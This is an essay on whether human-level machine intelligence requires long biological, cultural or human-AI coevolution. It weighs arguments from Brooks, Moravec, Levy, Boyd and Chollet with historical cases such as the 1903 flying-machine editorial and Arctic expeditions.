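# Does human-level machine intelligence need long coevolution with humans? The arguments and what they imply for the pace of AI

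## The claim and the timescales it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive work people can do. There is no agreed test for it, and authors differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about how far off such a system is, and part of the argument concerns where human intelligence came from. Nervous systems took hundreds of millions of years to evolve into human brains, and people then took tens of thousands of years more to develop farming, writing and science. On the long-timescale view, AGI will similarly need centuries or more of evolution, cultural growth or joint development with people. The near-term view is that engineers can skip most of this history, so AGI is likely within years or a few decades.

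### Three claims with one form

People who defend the long-timescale view often run three claims together, though each needs its own evidence.

The evolution claim is that natural selection took very long to produce intelligence, so engineering will too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the opposite argument, made by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, that if evolution produced intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to do so this century. Both sides accept that evolution took a long time, but they disagree about whether this shows that intelligence is hard to produce or only that natural selection is an inefficient way to search for it.

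The culture claim is that human-level intelligence is largely a product of culture, so machines need a cultural history to reach it. The premise comes from the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016) that individual cleverness is necessary for what people achieve but falls far short of explaining it. The forum post *Limits to Learning* extends the point to machines, arguing that an AI's intelligence depends on trial and error and cultural evolution just as a person's does, and that this process is slow.

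The joint-development claim is that general intelligence will belong to people and machines developing together, at a speed people can follow. Coevolution, its key term, means change in two populations or systems in which each alters the pressures acting on the other. In *The Coevolution* (2020), Edward Ashford Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, applies the word to software such as Facebook, which changes its users, who then change Facebook. A more recent paper, *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics* (2026), makes the bolder claim that social intelligence emerges from long interaction between people and AI systems, and that larger models and more training data cannot fully account for it. But social intelligence is much narrower than AGI, and extending the thesis to all cognitive work would need a further argument.

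All three claims have roughly this form:

1. A process took time *T* to produce human intelligence.
2. Machines must go through that process, or something equivalent.
3. Nobody can greatly speed it up.

It follows that AGI is roughly *T* away. If machines must repeat only a fraction *f* of the process, and can run it *s* times faster than it first ran, the wait is *fT/s*. For example, if engineers had to repeat one per cent of a billion-year process and could run it a million times faster, they would need ten years. Defenders of the long-timescale view think *f* and *s* are both near 1. Defenders of the near-term view accept step 1 but deny step 2 (they think *f* is tiny), deny step 3 (they think *s* is huge), or partly deny both.

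The joint-development claim does not fit this form well, because its *T* is the time people will need to learn, retrain and reorganise around machines. That time lies in the future, so fossils provide no evidence about it.

The three claims are also in tension, so they don't simply add up to one stronger case. If culture accounts for most of human intellectual ability, then brain evolution accounts for less of it, and the *T* in the evolution claim matters much less. Levy observes that human intellectual mastery has grown enormously over the past 50,000 years, while raw intelligence has probably grown far less since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Someone who relies on that observation can't also assume that engineers must replicate every million years of brain evolution.

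Few authors make the full claim and also give a date. Levy, whose premise provides much of the support for the culture claim, expects genuinely intelligent machines "some time in this century" and sees no obstacle in principle to machines having a culture. Lee, in *Are We Losing Control?*, argues that engineers steer technology much less than they think, but sets no date for AGI. *Limits to Learning* also sets no date. It expects AI to rise slowly but says that groups of AI agents could still become dangerous.

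The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the exception on dates. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford collected 18 guesses about the arrival of AGI for a book from Packt, and the two people willing to go on the record gave the earliest and latest dates: the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2029 and Brooks chose 2200. A year later, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks moved his date to 2300. He reasons that any AGI could drive, and that because Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to spread, AGI must take at least as long. Counted from 2019, that puts the earliest date for AGI between 2049 and 2069, and the argument gives no reason to choose 2300. In another essay, *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks concedes that nobody knows how long human-level AI will take.

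Readers therefore have to assemble the long-timescale view from separate arguments, and several of the people who made those arguments would reject the result. Forecasts range from a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that AGI may arrive "within the coming years", quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), to Brooks's date of 2300.

### What took so long

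In biological evolution, offspring inherit genes, mutations alter some of them, and variants that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common. What an animal learns during its life does not pass into its genes, so a lineage can adapt only as fast as its generations turn over.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. *Limits to Learning* discusses the example of counting at length. A child who counts to a hundred is using a tool that hardly anyone would invent alone. Western Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, and got a better system only when Latin translations of Arabic mathematics began to circulate in the 12th and 13th centuries. A schoolchild now learns that system in a few years. Inventing a piece of culture takes much longer than copying it, and the culture claim depends on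 machines needing the time it takes to invent culture rather than the time it takes to copy it. In a passage that DeLong quotes in *what is man that thou art mindful*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich writes that our ancestors' culture probably became cumulative over a million years ago.

That left plenty of time for culture to act on genes. In gene-culture coevolution, learned practices change which genes selection favours, and those genes in turn change what people can learn or do. Adult milk digestion is a well-studied case. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that splits milk sugar into simpler sugars the gut can absorb. In most people, lactase activity falls steeply after weaning, so milk sugar reaches the colon undigested and bacteria ferment it, often causing pain, bloating and diarrhoea. The main European variant that keeps lactase active is a single-letter DNA change about 14,000 letters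 from the lactase gene, and one copy is enough. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* reports that between 71 and 80 per cent of people in Germany and Austria carry it. Some Arab and African populations have different variants in the same stretch of DNA.

Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) report in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the first farmers of central Europe mostly or entirely lacked the variant, and that it would probably have brought no advantage without a supply of fresh milk. People began dairying within the past 10,000 years, and Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, describe strong selection for milk-digesting variants in several populations of Eurasia and Africa over that time. So dairying seems to have come first. It favoured adults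 who could digest milk, and villages with many such adults had more reason to keep herds.

*Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence* (Gerbault, Moret and colleagues, 2009) compares gene-culture coevolution with a rival explanation, that lactase persistence helped people absorb calcium in northern places with too little sun to make enough vitamin D. That would change why milk was worth digesting, but it would still require people who drank it.

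The long-timescale view depends on the pace of this change. *Discoveries and advances in plant and animal genomics* summarises ancient DNA evidence that the European variant became more common between about 3000 BC and AD 1200. This single-letter change in DNA took about 4,200 years, or roughly 150 generations, to spread, whereas a neighbouring village could have copied dairying within a few years.

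The engineering record is very short by comparison. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks traces today's systems from the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, through the success of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at labelling images in 2012, to large language models about a decade later. The table puts these dates and the older ones on the same scale. Its last column divides each age by thirty to give the factor by which the process would have to be shortened, by going faster or skipping steps, to fit into thirty years.

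| Starting point | Years ago | Source for the date | Saving needed to fit it into 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | under 1 billion | Shulman and Bostrom | up to 33 million times |
| Genus *Homo* | about 2.8 million | standard textbook date | 93,000 times |
| Cumulative culture | probably over 1 million | Henrich, quoted by DeLong | over 33,000 times |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | Levy | 6,700 times |
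| Behavioural modernity (art, ornament, complex tools) | 50,000 | Levy | 1,700 times |
| Farming, including dairying | about 10,000 | Stock and Wells, for dairying | 330 times |
| Writing | about 5,000 | standard textbook date | 170 times |
| Modern science | about 400 | standard textbook date | 13 times |
| Electronic computers | about 80 | standard textbook date | 3 times |
| Large language models in their present form | about 4 | Brooks | none |

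Some of these dates are uncertain. In 2017 researchers dated fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco to about 300,000 years ago, which makes *Homo sapiens* 50% older than Levy's figure, and many archaeologists doubt that modern behaviour appeared all at once. But errors of that size matter far less than the choice of row. A writer who counts from the first nervous systems must argue that engineers can't shorten the process by a factor of tens of millions. For a writer who counts from modern science, the disputed factor is about thirteen, which is far easier for engineers to achieve.

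### How engineers train a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers gather text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the true next token probability *p*, the training program records a penalty of −log *p*, which is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. After this pretraining, engineers train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the program makes the kinds that earned a reward more likely. The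 reward may be for a person's approval or a correct solution to a maths problem. Anyone who has the finished weights can copy them exactly, which, as Lee stresses, no living thing can do with what it has learned.

A model begins with text that people spent thousands of years learning to write. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that human cultural evolution generated the data on which the most capable systems have trained. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a proposal by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that goes further and treats the models themselves as a cultural technology, closer to the printing press or a market than to a mind. *Limits to Learning* compares pretraining to the way children imitate what others have already worked out. If that comparison is sound, a model covers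 a good part of the cultural *T* in months, by copying. The culture claim would then apply only to what copying text leaves out and what nobody has worked out yet.

### Whose level is "human level"?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting and vague standard. It shifts because people tend to value an ability less once a machine has it, as happened with chess. It is vague because no one has a principled way to combine a system's strengths and weaknesses into a single score. Published definitions also differ. Shulman and Bostrom's requires systems to match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, while the one in Google DeepMind's statement requires this only for most cognitive tasks, so a system could easily meet the second but not the first.

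An argument about timescales depends even more on which humans the machine has to match. A person who grew up without language or teaching has little beyond what biological evolution provides. An educated adult has the same kind of brain but has also spent some twenty years learning what earlier generations found out. A civilisation has millions of such adults, who divide the work, check each other's mistakes and keep records. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, accordingly places parity with the combined intellect of humanity later than parity with the human baseline.

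Levy's position makes sense only if we distinguish matching one person from matching a whole culture. Levy expects machines to become more intelligent than any person, but suspects they will not outcompete people intellectually because they would be competing with a whole culture. A writer who thinks AGI needs millennia of cultural growth may well mean something equal to a civilisation, while an engineer who expects it in five years more likely means something equal to one very capable colleague, so both could be right.

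## The case from the length of biological evolution

Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at MIT, used the history of life to criticize AI research in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. Many of his colleagues worked on logic, planning and expert knowledge, and he argued that they should have started with abilities that evolved much earlier. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish around 550 million, mammals 250 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge goes back a few hundred years. On a scale where this whole history takes one day, humans arrive about a minute before midnight and writing appears in the last eighth of a second.

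Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around a changing world and sense enough of it to stay alive and reproduce. Nearly all the time had gone on getting that far, so moving and sensing must be the hard part. The inference has four steps:

1. Evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than to add language and reasoning to them.
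2. The time evolution took to produce a skill measures how hard that skill is to produce.
3. What was hard for evolution will be hard for engineers.
4. So engineers will find perception and movement much harder than language and reasoning.

These steps give an order but no dates. The long-timescale view depends on two further claims, that machines can't reason at a human level until they can sense and move about as well as animals, and that engineers will take a very long time to get them there. Brooks held something close to the first claim in 1991, when he recommended building simple but complete creatures and working upwards.

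Kirsh (1991), replying to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but thought there was a limit to how far a creature without concepts could go. If Kirsh was right, getting from a robot insect to a robot that reasons could be a hard problem, even though the corresponding stretch of evolution was short.

### Moravec's hard and easy skills

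In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but could barely give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that sensing and movement are harder to engineer because natural selection has been improving them for up to a billion years, and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People underestimate how hard seeing and walking are because everyone is so good at them.

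Brooks counted how long evolution took to produce a skill, while Moravec counted how long selection has had to improve it. For eyes, Brooks's measure is the time before they appeared, and Moravec's is the 500 million years or more since then.

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is to engineer. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly, so there was little selection for the skill until human culture began to develop rapidly. On this account, a skill is hard to engineer if it is old and doing it better brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction.

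Erdil also suggests a rough rule: machines should sooner master the skills at which the best people far outdo the average person after the same training. The reasoning is that people differ little in traits that have been under strong natural selection for a long time. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another.

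Moravec's second explanation concerns computing power more than how hard a skill is to design. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) estimates the computing needed to imitate a retina. The retina sends signals about roughly a million regions of an image ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions to produce each signal, or over a billion instructions a second in total. For decades robotics researchers had computers that ran about a million instructions a second. These were about a thousand times too slow to imitate one retina, but they could do sums faster than thousands of clerks because arithmetic needs very few operations. If computing power was the main obstacle, machine perception should become achievable once computing is cheap, however long ago perception evolved.

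All of these arguments predict that machines will master abstract reasoning early but will be late to acquire bodily skill and the common sense people use without noticing, such as knowing how to get past a chair that blocks a doorway.

### What machines could do by 2026

The prediction about reasoning has held up well. In December 2024 Erdil used the evolutionary argument to forecast that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. By the end of 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while people still did the plumbing. The test was not very demanding, because anyone who extrapolated from the chatbots of 2024 could have made much the same forecast.

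Robots have improved much more slowly. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, compares them with children. A four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb the stairs and open doors with kinds of handles they have never seen. A nine-year-old could do nearly everything a delivery driver does between the van and the porch, if the parcels were light. Brooks knows of no robot that has come close to doing this job, even in a laboratory. Humanoid robots dance and somersault in videos, but their batteries last only minutes and they need a person to help them up after a fall. Their makers' plans for putting them in homes rely on people controlling them remotely.

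Brooks has published dated forecasts since 2018, and he reviewed them again in July 2026. Most give the earliest year he thinks something could happen.

| Capability | Earliest date, according to Brooks | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that gets around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No laboratory demonstration |
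| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030, and by 2040 "I hope!" | Very slow progress on hands with fingers |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Nowhere near |

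In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks counts the two forecasts for 2028 as already correct, 18 months early, because he sees no chance of either robot going into use before then. He expects that the hands of robots in use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036, and he thinks no robot before 2050 will understand people the way a six-year-old does.

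Brooks is judging his own forecasts here, and he runs a robot company that takes a different approach from the humanoid makers. A "no earlier than" forecast is also hard to get wrong, since it fails only if the event happens before the predicted date. But some people in the humanoid business agree with him about the current state of humanoids. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, says that humanoids "are not yet well defined products".

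Some robots do work at scale. A company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and Brooks reports that by August 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo had a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. The taxis still need human help. During a power cut in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked busy junctions.

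The prediction failed for perception. Seeing is among animals' oldest skills, so AI should have taken longer to master it than research mathematics. But programs became much better at recognising objects around 2012, a decade before fluent chatbots and well before AI proved any famous conjecture. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, notes that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind this advance in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. The missing step was training neural networks on graphics chips. This history fits Moravec's explanation from computing power much better than his explanation from the evolutionary age of skills.

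A lack of computing power doesn't explain robots' trouble with hands, though. Moravec expected broadly capable household robots perhaps by 2010, running on five billion instructions a second. Erdil estimates that a single modern AI chip does between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, in the same range as a human brain. Instructions and operations aren't quite the same unit, but even the low end of that range is 20,000 times what Moravec thought such a robot would need.

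A shortage of the right data is a likelier cause. People have written an enormous amount of text, and a computer can check a proof or run a program to see whether it works. Nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel when they hold a slippery plate. Brooks thinks the companies training robots to use their hands are collecting the wrong data, and that their methods ignore the forces and inertia that make handling objects difficult. On this explanation, AI acquired language and mathematics early because they left a written record and allow quick checking. It would then be partly a coincidence that they are also recent in evolution, but perhaps only partly, because people write about what they think through consciously and rarely about how they balance.

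Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. He argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks, because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If they look only at tasks where people and machines differ, whatever is hard for one will seem easy for the other. This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against Erdil's version, which is a prediction about which particular jobs should be automated first.

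Progress on common sense is harder to judge. In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and science was far from solved, because it depends on common sense, which was supposed to be hard for machines. Results in mathematics and software later that year have made much of this out of date, although work in both fields can be checked quickly, which he thinks is not true of legal argument. Language models have learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text, but robots still can't use it to cross a cluttered room and climb a step.

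The strongest evidence against the long-timescale view is that machines achieved expert reasoning without an animal's body. In 1991 Brooks thought reason would be simple once the ability to move and sense was available. Machines can now prove theorems, even though they cannot do what a mouse does. They may benefit indirectly from human bodies by learning from human writing, but even then, engineers did not have to build the older skills of moving and sensing first. If AGI is defined to cover only cognitive work, slow progress on manual skills need not delay it much.

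### The 1903 editorial on flying machines

People argued from the pace of evolution to the pace of engineering long before AI. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had spent years working on a piloted flying machine, with $50,000 from the US Army. On 7 October 1903 it crashed into the Potomac at launch with his assistant Charles Manly aboard. Two days later the *New York Times* published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*.

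Its unnamed writer accepted Langley's mathematics and thought that, on paper, the machine should probably fly as well as "the average hen hawk". But wood, iron and canvas never behave exactly as calculated, and the writer thought that flight left too little room for error and that nature was better at correcting such errors than people were ever likely to be.

The writer then argued from evolution that birds had needed a great many generations to develop the right muscles, while Langley hoped to match them with worse materials "by a single act of creative genius". The writer added that a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can, whereas a machine is passive matter. If a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flier, and one with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics working together without a break might produce a real flying machine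 in one million to ten million years, assuming they could make materials both light and strong. The writer concluded that, to the ordinary man, the effort might seem better spent elsewhere.

On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright noted in his diary that he and his brother Wilbur had started assembling their machine. It flew on 17 December, 69 days later.

The worst step is multiplying evolution's time by a thousand to get the time engineers would need. The writer doesn't defend that number. In the formula *fT/s*, it sets *f* at 1 and *s* at one thousandth. The writer's only reason for expecting engineers to take longer is that a bird tries to fly and a machine doesn't. But engineers do the trying for the machine, and they can use what they learn in the next design, while a bird's efforts don't give its chicks better wings. The writer should therefore have made *s* much larger than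 1.

The estimate of *T* was wrong too. Bird flight took millions of years to evolve, so with a realistic figure the same rule would have put the first aeroplane billions of years away. The writer also left out the best evidence available in 1903 of how far off flight was, which came from Langley's own work rather than from birds. One of his unpiloted, steam-driven models had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

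The Wrights' flight refutes the rule that engineers always need at least as long as evolution did. But a single case can't show how often such forecasts fail, and this one is famous because the forecast was so wrong. The Wrights also solved a narrower problem than evolution had, since their machine couldn't land on a branch, feed itself or reproduce. Engineers often succeed by picking out the ability they want and building it differently. Brooks reports, for example, that suction grippers in warehouses have become much better than any robot hand at picking objects from a jumbled pile.

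Moravec made the opposite mistake with a similar comparison. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he matched the largest nervous systems of each era with the memory of large computers. Worm-like animals with a few hundred neurons lived over 570 million years ago, and machines with a few hundred bits of storage appeared around 1940. Early fish with perhaps 100,000 neurons, from about 470 million years ago, correspond to the computers of 1955, and the first amphibians to those of 1965. Computers seemed to gain as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so Moravec concluded that engineers were re-evolving mind at ten million times the original speed. He relied on this kind of progress when he forecast household robots for perhaps 2010, which was at least 16 years too early. The editorial writer and Moravec chose values of *s* that differ by a factor of ten billion, and neither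 could have worked out the right value from the history of life.

### When time taken measures difficulty

The long time that intelligence took to evolve shows that it was hard to produce only if selection favoured it during that time. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so selection favours one only where it helps an animal leave enough extra offspring to make up for that. Similarly, according to the 1903 editorial, a bird that flies badly usually doesn't need to fly well. Moravec's own figures show that the waiting time can be misleading. Small mammals with up to several hundred million neurons appeared about 220 million years ago, and brain sizes then changed only slowly until the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. Primates with up to several billion neurons followed soon afterwards. Larger mammal brains may have been quite easy to evolve all along, but of little use while dinosaurs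 were around.

Selection is also a slow way to search. Erdil notes that even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common in laboratory bacteria. An engineer can try several changes in a day and keep the best ones. If selection were equally slow at everything, the total number of years wouldn't matter to engineers, but the order of difficulty would still hold, which is roughly what Brooks and Moravec need. Its speed probably varied, though. Erdil concedes that selection may sometimes reach a nearly perfect design early, in which case the skill is old without being especially hard.

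Much of the time also went on problems that engineers never face, because they can buy parts such as motors and chips. About 84 per cent of Brooks's 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, and over 70 per cent before the first nervous systems. In that time life developed photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular bodies, while oxygen built up to levels that large animals could use. Leaving out the stages before nervous systems cuts *T* to under a billion years. It weakens the ranking less, because more than 99 per cent of the remaining time still passed before humans appeared.

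The ranking also changes if we count how often a skill evolved instead of how long it took. Language then looks hard and seeing fairly easy, because complex eyes evolved independently dozens of times, while language as rich as ours evolved only once that we know of. The short gap between apes and talking humans might mean that language is simple once the underlying abilities exist, as Brooks thought, or that it needed a rare piece of luck and then spread quickly.

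Brooks bases his own forecasts on how fast he has seen research and deployment move since he entered the field in 1976, not on how long evolution took. He now estimates that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take much longer. If his 1991 argument is right, robot hands should be among the hardest things to build, but he still hopes to see good ones on general sale by 2040.

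## The case that human-level intelligence grows out of culture

A defender of the long-timescale view can drop the argument from brain evolution and rely on the claim about culture instead. People 50,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but none of them could do long division. A machine with an excellent artificial brain but no culture would have the same limitation.

Levy developed this argument to reassure people who fear the singularity, a burst of growth in machine intelligence that would leave people far behind. It has three steps:

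1. People owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, and only partly to the problem-solving power of individual brains.
2. A machine could therefore have more of that power than any person and still lack what made people successful.
3. So greater machine intelligence need not bring greater intellectual power, meaning the ability to master new problems and outdo people at solving them.

Levy thinks that a person's unaided problem-solving is not much more impressive than a gorilla's. He expects readers to find this hard to believe, because they hold what he calls the Martian model, after the film in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives by scientific ingenuity. (The astronaut is a trained botanist, so even he relies on a lot of culture.)

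As Levy admits, the third step doesn't strictly follow. Machines might outcompete people without culture, just as people outcompete birds without being able to fly. They might be free of human biases such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes. Levy replies that this bias can be useful in a group. Two scientists who each favour their own theory will search hard for flaws in the other's, so together they check both theories well. He also doubts that faster processors would remove the need for mental shortcuts, since an unlimited number of facts might be relevant to even a simple choice, such as where to eat.

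Machines might also read the culture people have already written down and add their greater intelligence to it. Levy thinks this would give them a lasting advantage only if the world stopped changing, because otherwise they would need new culture as well. He borrows a result from the anthropologists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd that copying others works best when conditions change at a moderate rate. If conditions never change, genes can store the solution, and if they change very fast, old solutions stop working. But this result also counts against Levy, because he expects AI to make the world change faster, which would favour whoever can invent new solutions quickest.

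### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

In 1845 the British naval officer Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them the next year at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. Franklin had been to the Arctic before, and the expedition had a large library and three years' food. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

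Levy takes this comparison from *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), which describes some of what Franklin's men would have had to work out. Winter temperatures there average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They built snow houses whose walls stayed near freezing while the air inside reached 10 to 20 °C. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole, feel the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, and wait motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours.

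The two expeditions differed in more than their willingness to learn. Franklin had to feed over a hundred men in a place where Inuit lived in small groups, while Amundsen had a crew of six. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, its bows and arrows, and its leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). People remembered these tools but couldn't make them. For about 40 years they couldn't hunt caribou or catch many of the fish in local streams, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once,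 and their population grew.

Levy adds the case of Robert Burke and William Wills, who tried to cross Australia in 1861. Aboriginal people gave their party cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo themselves but skipped the step of roasting the seed cases first. The food filled them up but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

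People can easily leave out a step when they can't see what it does. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but a cook who cut the process short might taste nothing wrong and still eat enough cyanide to cause harm over the years. A clever person who dropped the steps that seemed pointless would do worse than someone who copied them all.

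Children do seem to copy in this way. In an experiment that Levy describes, an adult used a rake with the tines down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. After watching, chimpanzees flipped the rake over and used the flat side, which worked far better. Children tended to use it as the adult had. Boyd and colleagues also report that children in both Western and small-scale societies copy even the steps that look unnecessary when opening puzzle boxes, while chimpanzees mostly skip them.

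But copying alone can't build a culture. Boyd and colleagues explain why with an evolutionary model. Suppose that behaviour suited to current conditions brings a benefit *b*, and that the effort of working it out for oneself reduces this to *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids that effort, but benefits only if the copied behaviour still suits conditions. If the probability of that is *q*, an imitator gets *bq* on average. When imitators are rare, they copy people who have just solved the problem, so *q* is close to 1 and imitation spreads. As it spreads, imitators increasingly copy other imitators, so their information gets older and *q* falls. Imitation stops spreading when *bq* = *b* − *c*. At that point everyone gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if nobody had ever imitated.

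Culture therefore makes a population better off only if it also helps people produce new knowledge. It lets them copy when a problem is hard and work things out themselves when it is easy. They can start from the last generation's best bow and improve it slightly, which is much easier than designing a good bow from nothing. They can also combine features from several successful people's bows without knowing which features matter.

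Luck helps too. In 1824 Jens Reimer, an Inuit hunter in West Greenland, tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, like a European ship's rudder, but it didn't work very well. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude versions below the waterline, where the plate turned out to steady the kayak. Kayak makers spent the next 50 years improving it.

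### Pinker's rival account

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. He argues that people succeed by working out causes and effects and by cooperating. They can devise ways around the defences of plants and animals much faster than those defences can improve, which takes many generations. Language lets people share their ideas with almost no effort and still keep them. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved, beyond "what we call 'history'".

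His best example is a hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon watched among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked out an armadillo's burrow, blocked the exits and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. As Pinker says, the hunters had inherited some of this technique and improvised the rest.

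If Pinker is right, a machine that reasons better than people could work out a great deal of know-how for itself. If Boyd and colleagues are right, it would gain less from better reasoning, because much useful know-how came from generations of trial and error that no individual understood. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested both ideas by having people and simple learning programs build virtual artefacts. Human reasoning contributed a lot to innovation, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could make in the same time, especially when the population was large and only partly connected. The people in the experiment all thought at roughly the same speed, so it can't show how a lone machine that thinks a thousand times faster would do.

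Such a machine might have little use for culture. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that agents come to depend on social learning only when their capacity is intermediate. Agents with very little capacity can't support reliable social learning, and those with a great deal hardly need it. People look like an exception, since they are very capable and still learn most things from others, but the paper suggests this may be because people keep changing their own surroundings.

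Some researchers go further than Levy and hold that culture builds the mental abilities themselves. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, supporters of this "niche construction" approach think an ape-like mind needed only small changes, such as to attention, working memory and tolerance of others. In their view, people then built surroundings full of organised information, and children who grow up in them learn to read, do mathematics and understand what others are thinking. If this is correct, the brain is the easier part to engineer, and most of the work is in giving it something to learn from.

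### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the widely used programming library Keras, applied a similar view to machines in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until AIs far surpassed people.

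Chollet argues that intelligence depends on the whole situation a brain is in, not on the brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence. Someone with great potential who lived 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. In a summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that our environment, not our brain, now limits our intelligence.

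Chollet also argues that most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, mathematics, science and computers. Civilisation uses these to make better ones, so it has been improving itself for a long time. Yet progress has been roughly linear, because whenever one part improves, other parts limit the overall gain. Physicists arguably achieved no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He expects AI to join this process without changing its pace.

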